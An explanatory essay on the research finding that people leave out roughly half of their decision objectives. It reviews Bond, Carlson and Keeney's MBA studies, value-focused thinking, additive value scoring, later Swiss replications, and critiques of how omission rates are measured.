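# People's failure to list their own objectives before decisions

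## Decision objectives and their place in a choice

People who list their objectives for an important decision usually leave out about half of the objectives they later endorse when shown a fuller list. They rate the omitted objectives nearly as important as the ones they listed. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports both results for business students choosing a degree program or a summer internship, and describes a similar shortfall among executives setting the aims of a new software company.

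The finding belongs to decision analysis, a field that divides a choice into what the person wants (the objectives), what the person could do (the options) and what would probably follow from each option. Most of the field's methods are for the later steps, in which an analyst compares and scores the options, and all of these methods require a list of objectives first.

### Objectives, alternatives, means and ends

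An objective is something a decision maker wants to achieve through a decision. Some writers use "criteria" or "goals" to mean much the same thing. Someone planning a summer vacation, an example from Bond and colleagues, might want to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep the cost down. An alternative is an option the decision maker can choose, such as a week in the mountains or a fortnight at a cousin's house.

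Decision analysts usually write an objective as a verb and an object with a direction of preference, so "cost" becomes "minimize cost". Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, credit this format to Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst who co-wrote the 2008 study and much of the literature behind it. The format is useful because a noun alone can conceal a disagreement. If two people both write "location", one may want to live near their parents and the other far from them.

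A fundamental objective matters for its own sake in the decision at hand, while a means objective matters only because it helps achieve another objective. The same words can express either. Bond and colleagues give the example of "increase my knowledge" as an objective for someone choosing a course of study. For a student who wants the knowledge only because it makes a pay raise more likely, it is a means to "increase my salary". It is a fundamental objective for a student who likes knowing about the subject and would want the knowledge even without a raise.

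People can tell whether an objective is a means or an end by asking why it matters. If the answer is another objective, the first is a means. Where the questioning should stop depends on the decision. Keeney's example, according to a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*, is the US Environmental Protection Agency's handling of carbon monoxide. The agency could try to minimize emissions, the concentration in the air, people's exposure, or the harm to their health. Each of the first three is a means to the next. If the agency takes health as its end, it has more options, because cutting emissions is only one way to protect health.

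People need fundamental objectives to compare alternatives, while means objectives are mainly useful for thinking up new alternatives. Bond and colleagues did not separate the two in their studies, because what is a means for one participant may be an end for another. This makes the headline figure harder to interpret. A student who wrote "increase my salary" and later ticked "increase my knowledge" may have missed only a means to an objective already listed. Bond and colleagues think their participants overlooked objectives of both kinds, which seems likely, but their design cannot show what proportion were of each kind.

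### The additive value function

Once a person has a set of fundamental objectives, the simplest way to score the alternatives is an additive value function:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

or, more compactly, V(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a). Here a is an alternative and V(a) is its overall score. There are n objectives, and i stands for any one of them. The term vᵢ(a) is how well alternative a does on objective i, on a scale that runs from 0 for the worst level worth considering to 1 for the best. The weight wᵢ fixes how much objective i counts. Weights are never negative and by convention add up to 1. The alternative with the highest V is the one to choose.

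It is easy to misread a weight as the importance of an objective in general. What it expresses is the value of moving from the bottom to the top of that objective's scale, compared with the same move on the other scales. If every internship on offer pays within a few dollars of the others, pay should get a small weight, however much the student cares about money. Keeney makes a related point in *Value-Focused Thinking*. To call casualties five times as important as costs means nothing, whereas it does mean something to call a saving of five million dollars as desirable as one casualty fewer. (The importance ratings in the 2008 study are of the general sort, so a high rating for an omitted objective does not by itself settle what weight the objective should have had.)

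Now suppose that a student is choosing between two internships and cares about pay (weight 0.4), learning new skills (0.3) and living near family (0.3). The numbers are invented. Internship A scores 1 on pay, 0.5 on skills and 0 on closeness to family. Internship B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Then

V(A) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55

V(B) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65

and the student should take B. If family never came to mind while the student was making the list, the third term drops out of both sums and A wins by 0.55 to 0.35. That is exactly the result of keeping all three terms and setting w₃ to zero. Scaling up the two remaining weights so that they again add to 1 doesn't help, because it multiplies both scores by the same number and leaves A in front. The same holds for a list of any length: a person who holds n objectives and writes down m of them gets the score that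 the full formula would give with a weight of zero on each of the n − m others.

Family counts for zero in the student's score because it did not come to mind, not because the student judged it worthless, but the arithmetic is the same either way. The zero applies only to a score worked out from the list. Someone who chooses between the two offers by feeling may lean towards B because of family without ever having named it. Models of choice built from what people report miss such unnamed objectives, and Bond and colleagues warn that these models will often suffer from omitted variable bias, the error that arises when a model lacks a factor that affects the outcome.

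Adding the terms up makes sense only if the amount of one objective a person would give up for some of another does not depend on how the remaining objectives turn out. If the student would give up pay to gain skills when living at home but not when paying rent in another city, a plain sum misrepresents what the student wants. Keeney thought that when this condition fails, someone has generally overlooked a fundamental objective or used a means objective in place of a fundamental one.

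### Starting from values instead of alternatives

In value-focused thinking, Keeney's approach, people work out their objectives before they look for or compare alternatives. Keeney (1992) argued in *Value-Focused Thinking* that values should be the basic notion in decision making because alternatives are only ways of achieving them. By values he meant whatever a person cares about in the situation. Objectives state those concerns in a form that an analyst can use.

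Most people look for a solution before they consider their objectives. When something calls for a decision, they take the first solution that comes to mind if it is good enough. Keeney (2021) calls this alternative-focused decision making and considers it a severe limit for anyone who wants a high-quality decision. That qualification is fair, because the habit does little harm and saves time when someone is choosing a sandwich.

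In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney used air pollution standards to show what can go wrong when people don't list their objectives. People who drew up alternative standards usually looked at air quality, measured in parts per million of various pollutants. If they had asked the people affected what they cared about, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs as well. A standard that looks best on parts per million could do badly on any of those, and no one would know until someone checked.

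The order might also matter because a person who begins with the options tends to find criteria by noticing how those options differ. An objective on which all of them do equally badly gives no reason to prefer one to another, so it is unlikely to come up, even though it would have sent the person looking for a better option. If neither internship is near family, comparing the two will not bring family to mind, and the student will not think of phoning the firm in their home town.

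Keeney recommended that people think about their values first, then go back and forth between those values and the available options. This is advice about how people should decide. The 1992 book assumes that thinking hard about values early leads to better results, but whether it does in practice is an empirical question.

### What makes a set of objectives good

Keeney named nine properties that a set of fundamental objectives should have. Simon and Siebert give a short gloss on each, which comes to roughly this:

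- Essential: the set contains only objectives that the decision maker has to consider in order to find the best alternative.
- Controllable: the choice of alternative can change how well each objective turns out.
- Complete: nothing that might reasonably sway the choice is missing.
- Measurable: each objective has a clear and unambiguous scale.
- Operational: the decision maker can get the information needed to rate the alternatives.
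- Decomposable: it is possible to judge performance on each objective separately and then combine the judgments.
- Nonredundant: no part of what the decision maker wants counts twice.
- Concise: very similar objectives share one entry.
- Understandable: everyone with a stake in the decision can follow the wording.

The first two properties determine how broad an objective should be. "Improve my quality of life" is too broad an objective for choosing a meal because, although dinner affects a person's quality of life, most of what that person can do to improve it has nothing to do with dinner. The additive score requires objectives to be decomposable and nonredundant, and means objectives tend to violate both requirements. Simon and Siebert mention "minimize response time" as an objective for automated driving systems. Response time matters because slow reactions hurt people, so scoring a system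 on both response time and safety counts the same benefit twice.

Each added objective makes it less likely that something important is left out and so gets zero weight, but it also makes the list harder to use. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues discuss this problem for large environmental decisions, where lists of objectives tend to grow too long. They argue that beyond a certain point, more detail draws attention away from the most important objectives and makes the weighting more prone to bias. One example is the splitting bias, which can occur when an analyst divides one objective into several. People may give the parts more total weight than they gave the whole, although the content has not changed. If "protect the lake" becomes six entries while "minimize cost" stays as one, the lake may gain weight only because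 it has more entries.

Dropping an objective to shorten the list may remove the one that distinguished two alternatives. Merging objectives is less drastic, but a merged objective can become so general that nobody is sure how to measure it, and stakeholders who no longer see their concern listed may not accept the result.

Some researchers find that lists of objectives are too long, while others find them too short. Marttunen and colleagues attribute this apparent contradiction to the setting. In public decisions, an experienced facilitator gathers the concerns of many parties, each of whom knows one field in detail, and some of whom press for objectives that favor the alternative they already prefer. The facilitator may also be reluctant to remove anyone's contribution. A person listing objectives alone has none of these pressures. The explanation is convincing, although Marttunen and colleagues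 also describe the decisions in the 2008 research as hypothetical, which is not quite right, because the students in one of the three studies were choosing a real internship at the time.

For someone working alone, then, completeness is the more pressing of the two. It also has to come first, because a person can merge two similar objectives, or drop one of them, only after writing both down.

### An old worry and a long-held assumption

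In 1772 Benjamin Franklin wrote to the chemist Joseph Priestley with advice on making difficult choices. Franklin thought they were hard chiefly because nobody can keep every argument for and against in view at once. By the time a second set comes to mind, the first is out of sight. He therefore divided a sheet of paper into two columns and listed the reasons for and against over three or four days, then weighed them and struck out those that balanced. Bond and colleagues quote the letter as an early statement of their own suspicion.

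Two centuries later, Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed a formal theory of this weighing in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Decision analysis had commonly maximized a single objective, such as monetary return. Keeney and Raiffa extended it to several conflicting objectives and showed how a decision maker could work out, step by step, how much of one to give up for another.

How people list objectives got less attention than how they weigh them. According to Bond and colleagues, researchers generally assumed that people who knew enough about a subject could list the relevant objectives themselves. This is a natural assumption, since an objective is something a person wants, and people seem to be the best authorities on what they want. Popular management advice also relied on it, as when Thomas Peters and Robert Waterman told managers in 1982 to "figure out your value system".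 Keeney, though, who had spent years helping clients identify their objectives, warned in *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) that listing a complete set of fundamental objectives takes creativity, time and some hard thinking. This was a practitioner's judgment, however, and Bond and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested people's ability to list their own objectives.

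## Measuring how many objectives people leave out

It is hard to test whether people leave out objectives, because nobody has a complete list of what a person wants. Bond and colleagues got around this by asking participants to list their objectives unaided, then mark the ones that applied to them on a long list of possible objectives. Any objective a participant marked but had not written down counted as left out.

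### The four-step procedure

All three of their studies used the same steps:

1. Participants write down every objective that matters to them in a particular decision.
2. They turn to a master list, a prepared list of about thirty objectives that might apply to that decision, and check the ones that are relevant to them.
3. They match their own objectives to the items they checked. On the first study's forms, each blank line carried a letter from A to S, and participants wrote that letter beside any master-list item that meant the same thing.
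4. They rank or rate the importance of the objectives they checked.

Step 3 sorts the checked items into two groups. A self-generated objective is one that the participant had already written in some form. A recognized objective is one that the participant had not written. The omission rate is the recognized share of everything checked:

omission rate = R / (S + R)

where S is the number of self-generated objectives and R the number of recognized ones. Items that a participant leaves unchecked play no part in it, and neither do objectives that the participant wrote but could not match to anything on the master list. One written objective may match several items, and several written objectives may match the same item, so S can be larger or smaller than the number of lines the person filled in.

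Ana, an invented student, is looking for a summer internship. In step 1 she writes five objectives: good pay (A), learning new skills (B), good people to work with (C), helping her career (D) and a short commute (E). In step 2 she checks twelve of the 29 items on Bond and colleagues' internship list. The table gives her matches from step 3 and her ratings from step 4, which run from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important).

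| Item Ana checks on the master list | Her own objective | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pays well | A | 8 |
| Offers new skills | B | 8 |
| Lets her meet interesting people | C | 6 |
| Has a diverse group of coworkers | C | 6 |
| Strengthens her resume | D | 7 |
| Is near family or friends | none | 9 |
| Is enjoyable | none | 7 |
| Could lead to a full-time offer | none | 7 |
| Is challenging | none | 6 |
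| Has a company culture she identifies with | none | 6 |
| Leaves room for personal interests | none | 5 |
| Gives her a substantial project of her own | none | 5 |

Ana has five self-generated objectives and seven recognized ones, so her omission rate is 7/12, or 58%. The commute is not counted because it matches nothing she checked. She rates her self-generated objectives slightly higher on average (7.0) than her recognized ones (6.4), but the objective she rates highest, being near family, is one she left out.

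Small decisions about how to count objectives change the omission rate. If Ana thinks that "helps my career" also covers a full-time offer, she has six of each and her rate falls to 50%. If she counts the commute as a thirteenth relevant objective, the rate is 7/13, or 54%. If the master list had split "enjoyable" into interesting work, a friendly boss and a pleasant office, and she had checked all three, she would have nine recognized objectives out of fourteen, a rate of 64%, without having forgotten anything more. An omission rate therefore measures a person's performance against one particular list, and a more finely divided list will tend to produce a higher rate.

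Bond and colleagues accepted every match that participants made, but found some of them generous when they reviewed the forms. One student wanted an internship with a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers, and matched this to opportunities to interact with senior managers. Another matched an enjoyable environment to making good networking contacts. Each such match counts a recognized objective as a self-generated one, so Bond and colleagues concluded that their figures overstate how complete people's lists were.

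However, overlap among the master-list items works in the opposite direction, by inflating the number of omissions. The internship list has separate entries for becoming more attractive to full-time employers, enhancing one's resume, working at a respected company and taking pride in a prestigious internship. A student who wrote "impress future employers", matched it to one of these and checked all four would be counted as omitting three objectives, though most people would say the student had thought of the main point. Bond and colleagues don't estimate the size of either effect, so it is unclear which is larger.

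### Three studies of business students

For Study 1, Bond and colleagues recruited 84 full-time MBA students from eight East Coast universities at an annual charity event, with a $5 donation for each participant. The students had already chosen a business school, but the instructions asked them to imagine that they were planning an MBA and had not yet picked one. They worked on paper for about fifteen minutes. The researchers wrote the 28-item master list after brainstorming and talking to earlier MBA students, and its items ranged from personal growth to the availability of electives. Twenty-two students filled in the forms incorrectly, which left 62. On average, these students wrote 7.4 objectives (nobody wrote more than 14) and then checked 13.6 on the master list. Of those 13.6, they had already written 6.0 themselves (self-generated) and had left out 7.6 (recognized).

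Study 2 repeated the task as a class exercise with 102 students on a weekend executive MBA program. The master list now had 31 items, because several people in Study 1 had added the diversity of students and faculty, the school's ranking and alumni support. The researchers analyzed 70 students, after excluding 17 who did not complete the master list and 15 who did not mark their ten most important objectives. These students wrote an average of 5.9 objectives, fewer than the first group, with a range from 2 to 15. They checked an average of 14.3 on the master list, 6.6 self-generated and 7.7 recognized.

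For Study 3 the researchers wanted a decision that was still open. They emailed about 250 first-year MBA students at a large southeastern university during the spring, when most were interviewing for summer internships, and excluded anyone who had already chosen one. Thirty-three students took part, for $20 and a chance to win a $100 gift certificate, and 28 finished. They had a week to think before sending in their lists. The researchers then wrote a 29-item master list, drawing partly on what the students had just submitted, and sent it out about three days later. The students checked 14.8 objectives on average. They had written 6.8 of these beforehand and recognized 7.9. (The two figures fall 0.1 short of the total because of rounding.)

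| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | MBA program, already chosen | MBA program, already chosen | Summer internship, still open |
| Usable sample | 62 of 84 | 70 of 102 | 28 of 33 |
| Items on master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Objectives checked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Omission rate | 56% | 54% | 53% |

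The rates in the last row are one average divided by another, because Bond and colleagues report counts rather than a rate for each person. All three rates are slightly above half. Bond and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that participants omitted "nearly half" of their relevant objectives, but they write "over half" in the discussions of Studies 2 and 3. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) later restated the finding as "up to half".

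The difference in wording matters little, because the data don't show which version is more accurate. Recognized objectives outnumbered self-generated ones by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.05) only in Study 1. In the other two studies, the difference could easily have been chance. The Study 1 rate also excludes objectives that students wrote but could not match to the master list, an average of 1.8 each. With these included, students generated 7.6 of 15.4 objectives, or 49%. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of all three studies.

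The number of objectives people leave out varies considerably from person to person. Bond and colleagues tested whether the number of recognized objectives was greater than zero, and the test statistic they report for Study 1 (t = 12.87 with 62 students) implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 around the mean of 7.6. Some students must have missed only two or three objectives and others a dozen or more. People may forget half of their objectives on average, but any one person's share could be far from 50%.

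The students in Study 1 could have left out objectives because they made little effort, since they were at a charity event and could leave sooner if they finished sooner. Bond and colleagues reasoned that if low effort explained the omissions, the students who wrote the fewest objectives would have recognized the most new ones. The correlation between the two counts was slightly positive, at 0.18, and not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against low effort than it seems, because a student who puts little effort into writing a list may also put little into checking boxes, which would push the correlation upward. Bond and colleagues also argued that the students had not stopped after the obvious objectives, because almost everyone had written some that did not make their own top ten. That is more persuasive, although a student can write down a minor objective without having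 searched very hard for the major ones.

### How important the missing objectives were

Leaving out half of one's objectives is not much of a problem if the missing half is trivial. Bond and colleagues concluded that omitted objectives matter almost as much as listed ones. They measured importance differently in each study, and some of the results support this conclusion more strongly than others.

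In Study 1, the students ranked their ten most important objectives right after the matching. On average, 1.4 of the top five and 4.0 of the top ten were recognized objectives. Ten percent of the students had failed to write down the objective they ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five.

The 71% needs a benchmark. If importance had no effect on what came to mind, each objective would have had an even chance of being on the student's list. About half of the students would then have missed their most important objective, about 97% would have missed at least one of their top five, and the average student would have missed 2.5 of those five. The actual figures are well below these, so students in Study 1 were much more likely to have written their highest-ranked objectives themselves than the others.

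People may really think first of what matters most to them, or they may give a high rank to whatever they thought of first, either because they want to look competent or because they infer that an objective must be important if it came to mind easily. Bond and colleagues also considered the opposite bias, in which students notice how many objectives they missed and exaggerate the importance of those.

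Study 2 used a delay to try to weaken all of these biases. The students circled their top ten objectives during the class exercise but did not rank them until about a week later, when each student received their ten by email. By then it would have been harder to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. This time 35% had failed to write down their most important objective, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The recognized objectives had an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for the self-generated ones (1 is the most important), a small but statistically significant difference.

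Bond and colleagues took the increase from 10% to 35% as a sign that Study 1 had given a conservative estimate. That may well be so, but the studies differed in more than the week's delay. The Study 2 participants were executive students in a classroom, initially wrote fewer objectives, and had a slightly longer master list. Study 2 had no group from the same class that ranked its objectives immediately, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the delay.

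The delay also couldn't have affected which objectives were in the top ten, because the students circled those right after the matching. Only 3.8 of the 7.7 recognized objectives, or about half, made the top ten. A much larger share of the self-generated ones probably did, because they had to fill most of the remaining places. The close average ranks therefore leave out the half of the recognized objectives that the students considered less important.

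Study 3 avoids this problem because the students rated every objective they had checked, on a scale of 1 to 9, about five days after completing the master list. Recognized objectives averaged 6.8 and self-generated ones 7.4. Both were well above the 4.7 average for a benchmark objective, which few students had checked but the researchers added to everyone's list. This is the best evidence for the claim that the missing objectives were nearly as important as the listed ones, although the sample was only 28 people.

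The gap of 0.6 points is small but was fairly consistent across students. The reported test (t = 3.98) implies that the gap was about three quarters of the standard deviation of the students' individual gaps, so most students probably rated the objectives they wrote themselves somewhat higher. An average rating can also hide a single important objective. Ana's recognized objectives had a lower average rating than the ones she wrote, but one of them might have decided her choice. The rankings in the first two studies are arguably more informative for someone about to make a decision, since they show how often people left out an objective near the very top.

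### What a week of reflection did and did not show

Benjamin Franklin advised Priestley to let reasons accumulate over several days, and Bond and colleagues designed Study 3 partly to test whether something similar would close the gap. They asked the students to think several times during the week about which objectives were relevant to their internship, and encouraged them to talk to other people who might have useful input. They sent a reminder after about three days. The students were also choosing their internships at the time, with interviews under way, so they had good reason to think about the choice anyway.

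They still left out 53% of the objectives they later checked. So neither a fifteen-minute session at a charity event nor a lack of interest in an imaginary decision can fully explain the earlier results. The result supports Bond and colleagues' conclusion that considering a decision at several points in time is not enough to solve the problem.

Study 3 does not show whether reflection helps, because every student had the week and no comparison group had to write its list at once. The students left out 53% of their objectives. The data are equally consistent with a comparison group leaving out 70%, which would mean the week removed about a quarter of the omissions, or the same 53%, which would mean it had no effect.

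Comparing Study 3 with the other two does not help, despite their similar rates, because the decision and the students were different and the researchers had built the master list partly from the students' own submissions. Bond and colleagues also do not report how much time anyone spent thinking. Some students may have returned to the question every day, while others may have written their list on the last evening.

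The volunteers may not have been typical either. Bond and colleagues presented the study as a possible aid to the decision, and roughly one in eight of the students they emailed took part. The offer might have attracted students who were unsure what they wanted from an internship, but it might equally have attracted careful planners who would write better lists than their classmates. To measure the effect of reflection, researchers would have to randomly assign students from the same pool to list their objectives either immediately or after a week of thinking, and then give both groups the same master list.

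### Measurements outside business schools

The three studies cover 160 people, all business students. Few independent groups have repeated the measurement, and the follow-ups changed the procedure enough that their figures are hard to compare with those from 2008. The 2008 paper also studied software executives, but that work is not an independent, comparable replication, because the same researchers ran it and compared each person's objectives with a pooled list from the whole group.

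*Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019), the largest independent follow-up, surveyed 71 stakeholders online about five real decisions on regional wastewater infrastructure in Switzerland. Brainstorming produced an average of 3.3 objectives per person, and a master list produced 12. Haag and colleagues report that participants "consistently missed objectives they later considered important". The study extends the basic finding to public decisions, where people may speak for an organization or a town and not only for themselves.

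The average of 3.3 objectives is 73% below the average of 12. This is only a rough guide to how much people omitted, because it doesn't compare each person's self-generated and recognized objectives, as the 2008 omission rate does. Haag and colleagues also sorted the objectives into categories. The brainstormed lists covered 2.9 categories, compared with 5.3 with the master list, a smaller shortfall of 45%. A stakeholder who wrote one objective about water quality and missed three other water-quality objectives would have a large gap in objectives but none in categories.

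The same issue affects the most recent measurement, which comes from health care. Wyss, Inauen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, worked with 21 people in Swiss maternity care: seven women with higher body weight, nine midwives and five obstetricians. The participants wrote down goals for childbirth care on their own, then picked out any important goals they had not listed from an 18-item master list the researchers had drawn from the medical literature. They then had a discussion in a group workshop or an individual interview, and within three days the researchers sent them an online questionnaire for rating the importance of the goals.

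Wyss and colleagues then grouped the objectives into eight fundamental goals. The average participant had 5.38 of the eight, of which 4.33 were self-generated and 1.05 recognized. Recognized goals made up 18% of a participant's total on average, although individuals ranged from 0% to 71%. This average is far below the rate of about half among the business students. Wyss and colleagues cite earlier research in which the corresponding shares were 25% and about 50%, so one earlier measurement was also well under half.

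The researchers suggest that their figure is low because there is a well-established idea of good childbirth care, which makes its goals easier to think of. That may be so, but their counting method would have lowered the figure for any subject. They gave credit for a fundamental goal to any participant who had written at least one item that belonged to it. The goal of a positive psychosocial experience of care covered nine of the 18 master-list items, including privacy, dignity, being well informed and freedom from stigma. All 21 participants had written something that fell under this goal, so nobody could have an omission there. If someone wrote "privacy" and later picked dignity and good information from the list, this method would count no omissions for that goal, whereas the 2008 procedure would have counted two.

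When a goal corresponded to a single item on the master list, the result could be closer to the earlier ones. The list had only one entry for bonding between mother and child. Eighteen participants ended up with the goal of a good start to bonding and breastfeeding, and eight of them (44%) had it only because they saw the list. This is one goal out of eight and a small sample, but it suggests that much of the gap between 18% and 50% comes from the size of the unit researchers count.

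The maternity study also shows that gaps in a master list make people look more thorough than they are, a weakness of every measurement that relies on one. One participant wrote that care should put little physical strain on the staff. Wyss and colleagues considered this important enough to be one of the eight fundamental goals, but it was not on their master list. The other twenty participants therefore had no chance to endorse it at that step, and if any of them would have, the count missed that omission. An overly detailed list has the opposite effect and makes people look more forgetful than they are.

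The Swiss results on importance are mixed. According to Wyss and colleagues, participants in the wastewater study rated self-generated objectives significantly higher than recognized ones, and 11% did not think of their most important objective unaided, which is close to the 10% in Study 1 and far below the 35% in Study 2. In maternity care, the highest-rated goals overall were low complication rates for mothers and for newborns, and about 15% of the participants who named each one did so only after seeing the master list. Self-generated goals averaged 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.80 for recognized ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with 21 participants could easily have failed to detect a real one. It is about 9% of the scale, a similar share to the 0.6-point difference between the two kinds of objective in the internship study.

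## Whether objectives recognized on a list were already held

Every omission rate rests on the assumption that people already held the objectives they check on a master list. The main objection to the finding is that people may get some of these objectives from the list. Ana, the invented student in the previous section, did not write down "is near family or friends" but later checked it on the master list and rated it 9 out of 9. Her check mark alone doesn't show whether she had forgotten this objective or only adopted it when she read it.

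### Three readings of a check mark

Ana may have wanted to be near her family all along but failed to think of it while writing her list (failed retrieval). Or she may never have thought about where to spend the summer, and concluded on reading the item that it matters because she misses her parents (construction). Or she may have checked the item because it sounded reasonable and checking it took no effort (mere agreement).

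The claim that people forget half of what they want is true only if most of the objectives they check on a list are ones they already held but failed to recall. The advice to consult a list is good whether Ana forgot the objective or formed it while reading the list, because in both cases she learns something that should affect her choice. The advice is bad if she merely agreed with the item, since she would then give weight to something she does not care about.

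The three readings predict different results:

| Observation | Failed retrieval | Construction | Mere agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People get a hint that names no objective | They often produce the missing objective | They sometimes produce it | They rarely produce it |
| The list includes a plausible item that does not apply to them | They leave it unchecked | They usually leave it unchecked | They often check it |
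| Researchers reword or reorder the list | People check much the same items | Some check marks change | Many check marks change |
| Researchers look at people's earlier choices | The choices already reflect the objective | They may not reflect it | They do not reflect it |

One person can do all three on different items, so the question is how common each is. Bond and colleagues wrote in 2010 that people listing objectives must either recall ones that already exist in their minds or construct them from more general knowledge, so they do not claim that it is all retrieval. Most of their replies to critics address low effort and mere agreement.

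### Low effort

As the previous section explained, the correlation of 0.18 is only weak evidence against low effort. But even if low effort explains the omissions, it would undermine only the claim that people are unable to list their objectives, because a student who left out an objective through haste still held it.

An experiment in the 2010 paper suggests that effort matters. MBA students listed their objectives for an internship and then got a second chance. Students who were only asked to review their lists added an average of 0.55 objectives, while those who first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt added 2.77. Many students had evidently stopped before they ran out of objectives, which undermines the earlier reply about effort. The result also counts against the explanation that people merely agree with objectives they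 are shown, because the message named none.

Across all versions of the request, students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28 on the nine-point scale). The message may have raised the ratings of the additions, because it told students that the objectives people miss are just as important as the ones they list. Students who only reviewed their lists did not see this message and rated their additions higher than their original objectives, but only six of them added any.

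A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how many of the objectives people recognize on a list they can come up with without it. Twenty doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic, then tried again under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They then saw a master list and checked 21.9 items on average. Their first lists had covered 9.6 of these, and the second attempt added 2.9 of the missing 12.3, or about a quarter.

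The students could come up with that quarter of the objectives without reading them. The other three quarters could be of any kind. The experiment also can't show whether students remembered an objective or constructed it, since a student looking at a heading could do either as easily.

### Wanting to look thorough

People might check extra items to seem thorough. Bond and colleagues think this improbable because their participants were anonymous and because people would be unlikely to give high importance ratings to objectives they had added for show. The anonymity argument is convincing for the paper forms in Study 1 but weaker for Studies 2 and 3, in which the researchers emailed each student a list of that student's own objectives and the student replied with rankings or ratings.

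In all three studies, students checked only about half of the master list, so they were not checking everything. But how readily people check a box seems to vary. Students in Study 1 checked an average of 13.6 of 28 items about choosing an MBA program. When Bond and colleagues gave another group of MBA students a 28-item list about the same decision for the 2010 paper, the average was 18.0. The later group may have had more objectives or a lower threshold for calling an item relevant, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

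In a survey for the 2010 paper, 94 students listed their objectives for buying a poster, checked a list of 36 objectives, and then answered a question about why they had missed some. Only six said their own lists had been complete. But the question began with the statement that people "are frequently surprised by how many of their poster objectives they fail to list", which encouraged the students to accept that they had missed some.

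### The bogus and baseline objectives

Bond and colleagues delayed the importance ratings to reduce bias. In Study 3, the internship study, they also added two objectives to the list that each student rated.

One of the objectives the students rated, "allows me to mentor other employees", was bogus. It had not been on the master list, and no student had written it. The researchers expected students who were paying attention to rate it low, and its average rating was 2.9 out of 9.

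The other was the baseline objective mentioned in the previous section, "helps me improve my communication skills". Only five students had checked it on the master list, but it still averaged 4.7, close to the midpoint of 5, which gives a sense of how students used the scale. Recognized objectives averaged 6.8, a little over three quarters of the way from this baseline to the average for self-generated objectives (7.4).

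These checks rule out the possibility that students gave high ratings to whatever the researchers sent them. Almost all the other objectives on each student's list were ones the student had called relevant, but students still rated the bogus objective lower.

They are much weaker evidence about the check marks. The bogus objective was not on the master list, so nobody could check it, and the study can't show how many would have. It was also easy to reject, since summer interns are rarely in a position to mentor anyone. The baseline comparison is weak because most students had declined to check the baseline objective and so would probably rate it below the ones they had checked. That would happen even if a fair number of the check marks were mere agreement, as long as the rest were sincere.

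Neither check tests whether people formed an objective while reading the list. If Ana decided only on reading the item that being near her family mattered, she would still rate family high and mentoring low.

### How finely the list divides a concern

Some recognized objectives may be more detailed versions of something the person already wrote, rather than forgotten or new objectives. As the previous section explained, the omission rate depends on how detailed the master list is and how people match their objectives to it. These two factors also interact.

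Suppose that Ben, another invented student, cares about pay, learning, the people and the location when choosing an internship, but writes down only pay and learning. The table shows his omission rate on five versions of the procedure. He checks every item in each version, and "split" means that the list has three entries for a concern instead of one.

| Master list and matching | Self-generated | Recognized | Omission rate |
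|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for each concern | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Pay and learning split; he matches all related entries | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| People and location split | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| All four split; he matches all related entries | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| All four split; he matches only the closest entry | 2 | 10 | 83% |

Ben has forgotten the same two things in every row. A more detailed list raises the rate only when the extra entries fall under concerns the person left out, or when the person matches narrowly.

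Bond and colleagues noticed some overly generous matches, which could have led them to miss a fair number of omissions. Students in Study 3 checked an average of 14.8 objectives, so one such match per student would lower the measured omission rate by about seven percentage points, from a true 60% to 53%. Bond and colleagues do not report how many matches were doubtful.

Their case study of a software company shows with real data that counting the same interview answers in more detail raises the share of objectives missing. Keeney interviewed twelve executives at Seagate Software, a new firm that the disk-drive maker Seagate Technology had assembled from about a dozen acquisitions. The executives' pooled list had 39 specific objectives in eight categories. They had named at least one objective in 62 of the 96 combinations of executive and category, which leaves 35% missing. When each specific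 objective is counted separately, they had covered 170 of 468 combinations, which leaves 64% missing.

Bond and colleagues use the second count and write that the executives listed only 36% of the specific objectives they later recognized as relevant. But they describe a consensus among the managers that the pooled list represented what the company wanted, not twelve people each going through 39 items and checking the ones they held. An executive could accept the whole list as a fair statement of the company's aims without caring about every entry, so the objection that people merely agreed with the list applies more strongly to this figure than to those from the student studies.

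### Open and closed survey questions

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes a 1979 experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. They used an open version of the question, which people answered in their own words, and a closed version, which offered five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Nearly 60% of the answers to the open version fell outside those five categories.

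A list can also make an answer much more common. After the US election of November 2008, the Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. According to QuestionPro, a survey software company, 58% chose the economy from a list, but only 35% volunteered it without one. Answers classed as "other" rose from 8% with the list to 43% without it. The list may have reminded some voters of the economy, and it may have led others to settle for the closest available answer.

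Settling for the nearest answer is less of a problem with a master list, because people can check as many items as they like and have already written down their own. But the survey results show that neither format is a neutral record of what people care about. People may care about an answer they didn't volunteer, and they may pick one from a list that they wouldn't have named themselves.

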